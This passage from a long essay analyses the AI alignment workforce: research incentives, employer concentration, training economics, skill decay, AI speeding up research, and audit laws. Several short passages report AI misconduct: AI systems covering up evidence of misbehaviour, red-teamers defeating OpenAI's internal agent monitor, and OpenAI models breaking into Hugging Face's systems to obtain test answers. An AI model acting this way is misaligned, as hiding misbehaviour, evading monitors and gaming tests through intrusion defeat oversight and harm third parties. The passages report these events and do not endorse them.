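The researchers in Kitcher's model spread out because only success earns them credit. In alignment research, people also earn credit, jobs and grants for results that may contribute little to solving the main problem. John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that these rewards have drawn most of the field toward easy problems. Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of how minds form concepts, compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

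His argument is about who stays in technical research. He imagines a researcher called Alice who works on how to get a model to report what it knows even when a false answer would please its overseers more. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. He gets some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress. Alice understands her problem better than Bob understands his, but Bob stays in technical research. Newcomers looking for a topic or a mentor therefore find people like Bob.

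If Wentworth is right, a larger field could make very little difference. Suppose 100 newcomers in the earlier example all choose a third approach that produces plenty of papers but has at most a 2% chance of solving the problem. They would raise the combined chance from 60% to less than 61%. Wentworth would rather recruit people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He explained in a reply to readers that such people know a lot of applied mathematics, which helps them find a way to approach a hard problem.

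Several readers of *The Field of AI Alignment* disputed the examples the argument relies on. One objected that the known theoretical problems with Alice's and Bob's topics don't rule either topic out, and that researchers often give up at the first apparent obstacle. If so, Alice may have stopped too soon.

Another reader argued from the history of AI that work that seems to avoid the hard problem can turn out to be progress on it. Some language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning, but the networks led to much more capable systems. Wentworth replied that most research is bad in most fields, including alignment, but his complaint was that the bad alignment work is also the most popular. The reader answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, because many academics had ignored some of the most important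 papers on scaling up models.

Researchers could test part of Wentworth's argument by following the fellows who began with theoretical problems and those who began with experiments, and recording who changed topics, who left, and why. If the first group left no more often than the second, his account of who stays would look doubtful. A higher rate of leaving would not prove him right, since they might have had good reasons to drop those problems. Ma and colleagues offer a little indirect support. The protégés of future prizewinners had fewer citations than their peers for about ten years, so a field that kept only people with quick results might have lost some of them.

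His proposal also creates a problem for donors. As one reader noted, if good work on the hardest problems produces nothing recognizable for years, a donor can't easily tell it from bad work. Recruiting people with a physicist's training doesn't solve this, and the proposal gives no indication of how many to recruit.

Wentworth conceded that interpretability could plausibly deal with the core problems of alignment if researchers had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. Ten times as many people might do the same work in the time available, but only if they can divide it up.

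### Research that more people do speed up

Critics of the idea that progress depends on one central problem point out that many fields advance through improvements that can be made separately. Much research on making AI models more capable works this way. One team finds better training data, another improves the training algorithm, and another writes faster code. A company can then use all three, usually without much trouble. Mechanical engineering and medicine have also made a lot of progress this way.

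More people clearly help in this kind of research. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test cases, each person finds one improvement, and each improvement removes a tenth of the misbehavior that remains. The first ten people bring the rate down to about 7%, and the next ten bring it down to about 2.4%. The second ten remove roughly a third as much misbehavior as the first ten, but that is still about two-thirds of what was left.

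Some alignment research already fits this description. Kutasov and colleagues changed one ingredient of their training data at a time, so twenty teams could each test a different one at the same time. Employers' strong preference for Iterators, who develop existing agendas, also makes sense if there are many such improvements to find.

Defenders of Wentworth's view can reasonably reply that these fields had already solved their central problem. Engineers can improve an engine part by part because they know how engines work. If future AI systems are built differently, improvements to today's training methods might not carry over to them. But researchers don't always notice when a central problem has been solved. Many people didn't see that neural networks were good enough to build on, so disagreement about today's alignment methods doesn't prove that they can't be built on.

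Even in engineering, people can divide up the work only after someone has decided what the product must do. The designers of a surgical robot, for example, must first determine which instruments it will hold and how far its arms must reach. If they get this wrong, even a hundred excellent engineers will build the wrong robot. The equivalent mistake in alignment would be to spend years reducing misbehavior on tests that models have learned to recognize.

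The two views probably describe different parts of the field. A larger workforce would speed up work on training data and evaluation tools sooner than it would help theorists who don't yet agree on what an agent is. The separable work might even allow something like a staffing standard. Suppose a regulator required a model's misbehavior to fall from 20% to 1%. If each improvement removed a tenth of the remaining misbehavior, that would take 29 improvements. If a team of four finds two a year, 15 teams, or 60 people, could finish in a year. The calculation would be about as simple as the one for a reactor crew, but it requires improvements that keep coming at a steady rate and a test that people can trust. With a test like the one on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, the same calculation would give a required workforce of zero.

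## How few employers there are, and why it matters

Even if a regulator could calculate that the field needed 60 more people, somebody would have to hire them, and alignment researchers have far fewer places to apply than security analysts do. Critics of the comparison consider this a serious difference because the usual remedies for a shortage are supposed to need many employers.

### What many employers provide

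Security analysts can work in many industries and many parts of the country. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, computer systems design companies employ 22% of them, finance and insurance 17%, and the information industry 9%. More than a third work outside the five industries that employ the most analysts. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reports 514,359 job listings between May 2024 and April 2025 in CyberSeek, a government-supported database of the US security job market. Some were for related technical jobs that require substantial security skills. Virginia had the most listings of any state, but only about a tenth of the total.

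An analyst who learns to investigate break-ins at a bank can use most of that skill at a hospital or a software company, so the training keeps much of its value if the bank cuts its security budget.

A field with many employers also gives a capable person more chances to be recognized. If each employer has a 30% chance of spotting a good candidate, one who applies to three has a 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 66% chance of being spotted by at least one, and one who applies to ten has a 97% chance. This assumes that employers judge independently, but references matter so much in alignment that five rejections may all reflect one senior researcher's opinion.

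Cybersecurity has many employers, so no single organization's budget determines how many jobs there are. This protects workers less when employers cut back at the same time, as they seem to have done in 2026, when CyberSN counted about a quarter fewer job advertisements than the year before.

### Who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at other employers too, from specific training, which raises productivity only at the firm that provides it.

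Imagine an analyst whose work is worth $100,000 a year to a bank. A $10,000 course would raise that to $120,000. What the bank gets back each year is

output after training − wage needed to keep the analyst.

If the course is general, other employers will offer her up to $120,000, so the bank has to pay $120,000 to keep her and never recovers any of the $10,000. *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* calls this a central proposition of the theory: workers pay all the costs of general training and receive all the benefits. They can pay by accepting a lower wage while they learn, as apprentices once did.

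If the course teaches her only about the bank's own systems, other employers will still offer $100,000. The bank can pay her $110,000, keep the other $10,000 and recover the cost in a year. Both gain, so both have a reason to help pay for the course.

Employers pay for general training more often than this theory predicts. One explanation is that changing jobs is harder than the theory assumes. If rivals would offer the analyst only $112,000, perhaps because they can't tell how good the course was, the bank keeps $8,000 a year and recovers its money in 15 months. Wage data give this some support. In one analysis, general training raised wages more when a previous employer had paid for it than when the current employer had, which suggests that employers keep part of the gain while the worker stays.

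When many employers can use a worker's skills, the worker can take them elsewhere, so each employer has less reason to pay for training. An employer with few rivals has more reason to train its own staff, which undermines the idea that training needs many employers.

Alignment researchers need both general and specific skills. Any AI company can use someone who writes good machine learning code, including for work unrelated to safety. Fewer employers will pay for someone who can judge whether an alignment result is meaningful. Knowledge of one company's internal tools is specific in Becker's sense, because it is useful only at that company.

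Becker's theory also helps explain why alignment employers want recruits who need little supervision. A senior researcher at a small nonprofit might spend a year teaching a newcomer good judgment, only for an AI company to hire that person at a higher salary and get the benefit of training the nonprofit paid for. A donor can avoid this problem by funding a fellowship, because the donor may not mind which safety team the graduate joins. But the donor loses out if the graduate goes to work on making models more capable.

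Employers can also make it harder to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses that barred some AI researchers from joining rival firms for 6 to 12 months. These clauses protect the company's spending on training, but they leave researchers with even fewer employers to choose from. Still, a researcher with two or three possible employers has some power to object. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

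### How many employers alignment has

A count from September 2025 put the AI safety field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent. The estimate for 2022 was 300 in technical work and 100 in other work.

On the technical side, there were 620 people at 68 active organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute was the largest, with 50 people. Anthropic had 40, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) 31 and Google DeepMind 30. More than half of the organizations had five people or fewer, while the ten largest had nearly half of the people.

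These numbers are rough. The person who made the count used an AI research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites to estimate each one's staff. For the big AI companies, the estimates came partly from their published research. The list includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also includes 20 people at MATS, although MATS mainly trains researchers.

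The omissions are probably larger than these errors. One academic objected that the count measured how many people work at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. It missed university researchers who do similar work under another name, and the academic suggested looking for more at Chinese research institutes. The non-technical figure overcounts in places. It lists 25 people at one Cambridge center, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

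The biggest uncertainty is about the AI companies. The count includes 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, or 14% of the total. That looks low if Kidd was right that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, put the number much higher, at roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or only 3.4% of their combined staff. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, points out that the column doesn't define "safety", so the total may include policy staff and people who moderate how customers use the models. If all 373 belonged in the technical count, the field would have 620 − 85 + 373 = 908 people, and the four companies would employ 41% of them. The leading companies' share could therefore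 be anywhere from a seventh to two-fifths.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. In the 2025 count, technical staff had been growing by an estimated 21% a year, which would mean about 130 new posts in the following year, far fewer than the 2,000 or more people due to finish fellowships in 2026. Even if the count missed two-thirds of the field, the same growth rate would mean fewer than 400.

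Some posts also open up when people leave, and some fellows go back to their degrees. But so few new posts are hard to reconcile with MATS's figure that 80% of its earlier fellows went on to work in AI safety, unless most other programs place a much smaller share of their fellows, the count misses a great many jobs, or both.

### Safety research outside the safety organizations

There is good evidence that a lot of safety research happens elsewhere. A 2026 analysis used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, including 9 from 2019 and 999 from 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

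The analysts then checked the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgments for links to a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one, or about 16%.

The true share is probably higher, because the list of organizations was incomplete and the search could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Conference papers also leave out much of what specialist organizations produce, such as blog posts and technical reports. Still, the number of papers linked to the listed organizations grew thirtyfold from 2019 while their share shrank, so most of the growth came from researchers outside those organizations.

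Those researchers are spread unevenly across alignment. Across all years, the analysis found 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, and 298 on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. It found only 34 on scheming and deception and 27 on the theory of agents. A student who wants to work on interpretability can probably find a supervisor at an ordinary university, but one who wants to study the theory of agents will find it much harder.

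A professor who writes one paper on red teaming may also have no plans to hire an alignment researcher. But universities give rejected candidates another way in, because a doctoral student can build a research record without getting into a fellowship. A reference from a supervisor outside employers' usual circle may still not count for much, though.

### One large donor

Many of the field's nonprofits depend on one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the safety papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10. By one rough estimate, it provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Its share of the field's total funding is smaller, because AI companies and governments pay their own researchers.

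When employers share a donor, the number of employers is a misleading guide to the risk of losing all their jobs at once. If ten nonprofits with ten researchers each have separate donors, and each donor has an independent 10% chance of pulling out this year, the expected loss is 10 jobs and the chance of losing all 100 is one in ten billion. If they all rely on a single donor with a 10% chance of pulling out, the expected loss is still 10 jobs, but the chance of losing all 100 is 10%.

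Having so few employers also means that a rejected idea has fewer places to go, and the rejection may not reflect a considered judgment. An estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has said that when it doesn't fund something, this is often because its staff haven't had time to think about it. Coefficient Giving also avoids some categories of projects because of constraints on how it positions itself.

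A large donor can be better than many small ones at spreading money across approaches, though. In Kitcher's example of two approaches to one problem, the field does best when some researchers work on the less promising one. If many small donors each back the approach that looks most likely to succeed, they may all fund the same one. A single large donor can see that nobody is working on the other and move some money there. But if the donor wrongly thinks the other approach is hopeless, there may be nobody else with enough money to keep it going.

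### Why nuclear power manages with few employers

Nuclear power is a direct test of the claim that training needs many employers, because its operators also have few employers. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* counts about 3,600 active licensed operators at US power reactors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a higher figure of 5,200, but it counts jobs in the occupation rather than active licenses, so it may include people still in training.

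The NRC has 95 reactors under regular oversight, according to Nuclear Engineering International, including one at the Palisades plant in Michigan that had not yet restarted. The NRC's *List of Power Reactor Units*, from February 2025, has 94 because it leaves out Palisades. Only 20 companies operate the reactors, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. Constellation runs 21 reactors, Duke 11, Southern 8, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, Dominion and NextEra 7 each, so six employers run almost two-thirds of the total.

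Twenty is far fewer than the 68 organizations in the technical safety count, but many of those 68 are tiny. A fairer comparison takes size into account. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each employer's share and adding up the results. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized employers that would be just as concentrated:

effective number of employers = 1 / (s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … )

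The answer is about 10 for nuclear power, using each company's share of the reactors, and about 30 for technical AI safety, using the 2025 count. The AI safety figure falls to about 13 if OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as Mentat reports, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind split most of the rest of Olson's total evenly. By either estimate, employment is no more concentrated for alignment researchers than for reactor operators.

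An individual operator is even less free to move than these numbers indicate, because a license for one of Constellation's plants is not valid at another. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, it may cover only certain controls at that plant. It expires after six years unless renewed, and ends earlier if the operator leaves the company or the company decides it no longer needs the operator to be licensed.

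Keeping the license also ties the operator to the plant. Operators have to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before they resume their duties. Each plant develops its own retraining program, which the NRC has to approve, and runs it continuously in cycles of up to two years.

Operators learn much that would be useful elsewhere, including reactor physics and how to work as a crew in an emergency. But a rival can't put a newly hired operator at the controls until that person has a license for the rival's plant. In Becker's terms, the law makes partly general training more like specific training, so the company that pays for it has a better chance of getting its money back.

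The company can also predict that it will need the people it trains, because a reactor may run for decades and the staffing rule requires a crew on every shift. There are 3,600 licensed operators, or about 38 per reactor, well above the minimum of 20 for a single-reactor plant. A plant has to show that it needs another operator before a candidate can take the exam, so it is unlikely to train many people who would have nowhere to work.

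Training can therefore work well with few employers, as long as demand is steady and the employer pays. Having many employers protects people who pay for their own training, such as a security analyst who earns a certificate before applying for jobs. Nuclear plant operators can do without that protection because they are usually hired before they train. They face a different risk, because their license becomes worthless if the plant closes.

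Alignment fellowships mostly train people first and leave them to find a job afterwards, in a market where a few AI companies and one donor strongly influence the number of jobs. An AI company could instead copy the nuclear arrangement by hiring newcomers into permanent posts and then teaching them on its own models and tools. It would need to expect the posts to last long enough to justify the training, but Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities substantially within a year. The company would also need permission to hire, which some of the large organizations MATS interviewed did not have, and senior researchers with time to teach.

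## How long skills stay useful

A company that trains its own researchers also needs the skills it teaches to stay useful. Critics of the comparison say operational fields have an advantage here because their tasks are stable. Stability only matters relative to the length of training, so task stability here means how long a skill keeps its value compared with how long it takes to train someone. A skill that lasts three years is well worth a month's training but may not be worth five years' training.

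### A half-life for skills

Suppose a skill loses half its value every H years, and training takes T years. The share of its value left on the first day of work is

2<sup>−T/H</sup>

| Training | T (years) | Assumed H (years) | Value left on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator's course | 2 | 20 | 93% |
| Doctorate in alignment | 5 | 3 | 31% |
| Alignment fellowship | 0.25 | 3 | 94% |

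Nobody has measured the half-lives of these skills. If skills learned in a doctorate and a fellowship have the same half-life, the doctorate would have to teach about three times as much for its graduates to start work as well prepared as the fellows.

The formula is hard on long courses, because it treats students as if they learned everything on the first day. A doctoral student who learns at a steady pace picks up a fifth of it in the final year. The average share left is then

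H / (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−T/H</sup>)

which is 59% for the doctorate and 97% for the other two.

A doctorate also teaches several skills that lose value at different rates. If half of its value is knowledge of current tools, with a half-life of one year, and half is research judgment, with a half-life of 20 years, then after five years the knowledge of tools keeps 3% of its value and the judgment keeps 84%. Longer-lasting skills might explain why future prizewinners' students pulled ahead only later in their careers, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

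People can also update their skills at work, as reactor operators do in retraining cycles of up to two years. With a 20-year half-life, a two-year cycle has to replace only 7% of what an operator knows. With a three-year half-life, it would have to replace 37%.

### Four editions of the NICE Framework

Revisions to the NICE Framework, NIST's catalog of security work, are a rough check on whether security skills are stable. NIST has reissued the catalog's contents four times since the start of 2024, and its *Change Logs* list the first two releases as major revisions and the others as minor.

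| Release | Revision | Work roles | New statements | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | major | 52 | 2,141 | 2,280 |
| March 2025 | major | 41 | 110 | 2,111 |
| December 2025 | minor | 41 | 45 | 2,148 |
| April 2026 | minor | 42 | 70 | 2,211 |

NIST's *NICE Framework Components v1.0.0* (2024) revised a list of 2,194 statements from 2017. It replaced 1,875 of them, dropped another 180, and kept 139 with at most spelling or punctuation changes. If each statement were a skill, 94% of security skills would have become obsolete in under seven years, which implies a half-life of about 1.7 years.

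The three later releases lead to a very different estimate. They added 225 statements, about a tenth of the current catalog. Even if each had replaced an old one, the half-life would be about 14 years.

The longer figure is more plausible. In 2024 NIST mostly changed how it wrote the statements. It abolished a category of 176 "ability" statements and moved their content elsewhere, and any statement it reworded counted as new. NIST merged two roles and added one, so the list of jobs hardly changed. The fall to 41 roles in 2025 is also misleading. NIST removed 12 military and intelligence roles because the US Defense Department keeps its own list of them, but the people in those jobs still needed the same skills.

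The later additions are mostly in new or expanding areas. In December 2025, 38 of the 45 new statements concerned AI security. In April 2026, half of the new statements described a role in managing supply chain risks, and the rest covered cryptography and secure software development. NIST seems to be adding to what security workers should know faster than it is removing old material.

But a skill can lose its value because the knowledge behind it goes out of date, which a catalog like this should eventually show. It can also lose value while the knowledge is still correct, because a machine does the work more cheaply, and the catalog may not show that. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, NIST said it would work on adding AI to existing roles, including the use of AI to do security work. The two releases since then have revised or added only two roles,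 cybercrime investigation and supply chain risk management. Neither is the job of sorting alerts, which systems like *SherAgent* aim to automate.

### AI and security work

AI models have recently become much better at breaking into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated networks, and in April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

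In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to go unsolved "for a lot longer".

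The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. A real company might have caught them. Still, the task was close to the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Someone who started a two-year course in penetration testing in autumn 2025 would have begun before any model could complete AISI's easier network, and would graduate after two models had completed the hardest one.

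Defensive knowledge seems to be aging much more slowly. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency believes that established security practices still work, and that organizations that neglect them now have less margin for error.

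The amount of work has grown. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Suppose a company used to install 20 urgent fixes a month and now has to install 100. At three hours each, the work rises from 60 hours to 300, or from less than half of one person's time to nearly two people's, but it requires the same skill.

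Companies could give some of this work to AI too. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For now, AI may reduce the value of some offensive skills while increasing the demand for defensive ones. A single forecast for cybersecurity skills would hide this difference, so a college planning its courses would need separate forecasts for offensive and defensive skills.

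### What alignment employers expect

AI also reduces the effort that some alignment work takes. When MATS Research interviewed employers in late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies said their processes had completely changed in three years. Teams were moving toward AI agents that build whole software features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code, and someone had to rewrite it later.

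The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more people with research judgment who could also direct AI systems. In a reply to a reader, the MATS Research study's author said that labs still wanted Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. The labs were therefore looking for people who could also set research directions, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

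If the employers are right, knowing how to run other people's experiments won't stay useful for long. A fellow who learned it in three months could still use it for a few years, but a doctoral student who started now would graduate at about the time employers expect to need it less.

Many people now learn judgment in junior research jobs. If AI agents take over those jobs, employers will save money at first, but fewer people will be learning to replace today's senior researchers. If Becker is right that employers won't pay for general training, individual employers won't do much to prevent this, and donors might have to fund the junior posts.

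These were only forecasts, and the employers may have been wrong about the timing. They were also describing the AI systems of late 2025.

### How much AI speeds up research

Better evidence on the speed of AI research came in November 2026, although it was about making models more capable rather than safer. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

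The true figure could be quite different. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

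Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Some employees' comments help explain where the speed came from. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more ideas with AI. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, but even if staff overestimated the effect several times over, their own work had sped up more than the company's progress.

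A survey from May 2026 found a similar gap (METR, 2026). Respondents said that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They may be using some of the extra speed on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

A METR (2026) note from July shows how this can happen. Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code as before. The note, which gives Thomas Kwa's opinion and not a view shared across METR, estimates how much more research that represents. One of its models is

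research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β is one half and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 times the research.

This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking about what to try. Suppose it can't, and each finished project needs fixed amounts of coding and thinking. A researcher who used to split her day evenly between them could at most double her output, even if coding took no time, because she would have only twice as many hours to think. She might write eight times as much code, but most of it would be for projects that came to nothing. A comment in the discussion of Kwa's note describes something similar, in which people can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often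 as before.

### Whether AI will supply the judgment too

If thinking limits research, AI makes research judgment scarcer. When code is faster to write, researchers have more experiments to choose from and more results to interpret, so people who do both well become more valuable. The employers' forecasts fit this view, as does the gap between personal speed and company progress. On this view, a program should teach judgment even if that takes years, because demand for it will have grown by the time the training ends.

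Other people think AI will soon supply the judgment too. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a similar division over AI research in general in *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers see full automation approaching, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software. Mowshowitz (2026) takes the first view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and he quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. If that happened, a researcher's judgment could lose most of its market value before someone starting a doctorate today passes the first-year exams.

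Extrapolating from a recent acceleration is risky, and METR's evidence is strongest for tasks whose results somebody can grade. AI developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding right answers. Some judgment in alignment could be trained this way. For example, an AI system could practice on thousands of hidden-goal tests, but nobody can grade the choice of a research agenda so quickly.

But this protects human researchers less than it seems to. People don't get quick feedback on their research agendas either, so AI may not have to be very good to match them. Choosing well also matters less when a team can run more experiments. Suppose that 2 of 20 possible research questions are worth pursuing. A team that can study only two will find 0.2 good ones on average if it picks at random, so it badly needs someone who can choose. A team with enough AI agents to study all 20 will cover both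 good ones without having to choose. It will still need someone to recognize which results matter, and that person will have ten times as many to read.

Another reason to keep people involved in alignment research is that a developer needs some reason to believe an AI system's report that a new model is safe. A good result can be misleading, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% was, and an automated researcher might be wrong or might mislead its users. People who can check such reports would be valuable even if AI did most of the research, though the field might not need many of them.

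Company-wide speedups don't measure whether AI has good judgment about alignment. A more direct test would give AI agents and experienced researchers the same computing budget and let each choose an alignment question and try to answer it. Reviewers would rate the questions and results without knowing who produced them, and again two years later. If the agents' results were as good as the researchers' but their questions were worse, judgment would still be scarce. If their questions were as good too, training people to choose questions would be much harder to justify.

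Someone deciding how to train people now can't wait for that. Suppose a three-month fellowship and a five-year doctorate both start in January 2027, and AI is equally likely to take over the trainees' work at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2036. The fellow would have nine months to use the training in the first case and 9.75 years in the second, or 5.25 years on average. The doctoral student would have no time in the first case and five years in the second, or 2.5 years on average. To match the fellowship, the doctorate would have to make each year of later work about twice as valuable, which it might well do if judgment takes years to learn. This calculation ignores the useful research doctoral students do before they graduate.

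Given this much uncertainty, the best arrangement is probably a short course followed by a closely supervised job. Newcomers start contributing within months, so little is lost if AI improves quickly, and they keep learning judgment for years if it doesn't. But this arrangement needs the same scarce supervisors as every other way of teaching judgment, and AI agents are now producing more work for them to check.

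## AI safety jobs that resemble operational ones

Many people who work on AI safety don't have to choose a research question, because an employer, a customer or a law has already set their task. Auditors check whether an AI company keeps its safety promises, evaluators test its models, and security engineers keep intruders out of its systems. Incident responders work out what happened after an AI agent causes damage, and product engineers build safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help making weapons.

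### How much of each task is fixed

Information security is the same occupation at an AI company as elsewhere, so the cybersecurity precedent applies directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of AI companies, lists the theft of sensitive data among the harms they have to prevent. Someone who has stopped outsiders from copying a bank's customer records can do much the same for the files that contain an AI model. An AI company can therefore recruit from the whole security labor market, and it has as much reason as a bank to trust a professional security certification.

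One part of the job is unusual, because an AI company also has to guard against its own AI agents. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. That month it also described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities.

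A product engineer's task can be just as definite. A manager might ask for a filter that stops 99% of a set of dangerous requests and refuses at most one harmless request in a thousand. Anyone can check whether the filter meets both targets. It is harder to choose a set of dangerous requests that resembles what real users will try.

Incident response starts with a definite question but can require an enormous amount of work. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. METR investigated the break-in. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each was only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading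 them all would take 65,000 hours, or a year's work for about 37 people.

METR had 35 employees, so it used AI systems for much of the transcript reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Collecting the transcripts was operational work, but the investigators needed judgment to decide when to trust one AI's summaries of another's transcripts.

### What the audit laws would require

Auditing has the clearest reported shortage. Many safety-minded lawmakers want "independent verification organizations", which would audit AI companies without belonging to the industry or the government. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills these organizations would need for a demanding system of oversight. Training more people may also take longer than many realize.

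In 2026, Illinois adopted a fairly undemanding rule that requires an outside auditor to check whether AI companies follow their own safety commitments. New York considered a similar rule but dropped it before the governor signed the state's AI law. Opponents of the Illinois rule said it was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls that argument weak, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, agrees with the opponents that the profession does not exist yet.

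It may not need to exist for this kind of audit. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, expects the four biggest accounting firms to do most of the work. Those firms already check whether companies follow their own written rules, and they could hire technical help.

Massachusetts may go further. Its senate wants annual compliance audits and, about every four months, an independent evaluation of whether a company's models pose catastrophic risks. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports the proposal, while Google and OpenAI oppose it. OpenAI has asked the state to copy Illinois instead.

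The proposal was not law by early December. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version contains nothing like it. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reported that new rules let lawmakers vote on such bills after the end of July. An unfinished bill still lapses when the session ends on January 5. The chair of the House budget committee said on December 3 that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills in negotiation, but the chair of the Senate's budget committee was optimistic.

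Congress has several proposals too. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors assess whether the largest companies' safety practices are good enough, which is harder than checking whether a company follows its own rules. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. The Great American AI Act, introduced in June, would require auditors licensed through NIST to examine companies twice a year. It would fine companies that don't comply $1 million a day and provide $100 million a year for the program, according to *The Auditor* on thesythesis.ai.

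### From a legal duty to a number of people

A legal duty to audit does something that no survey of alignment employers could do, which is to create a workload that people can count. Suppose a law like the Massachusetts proposal covers six developers. Each of them needs three evaluations a year, by 8 people working for 6 weeks, and one audit, by 5 people working for 8 weeks. The total is

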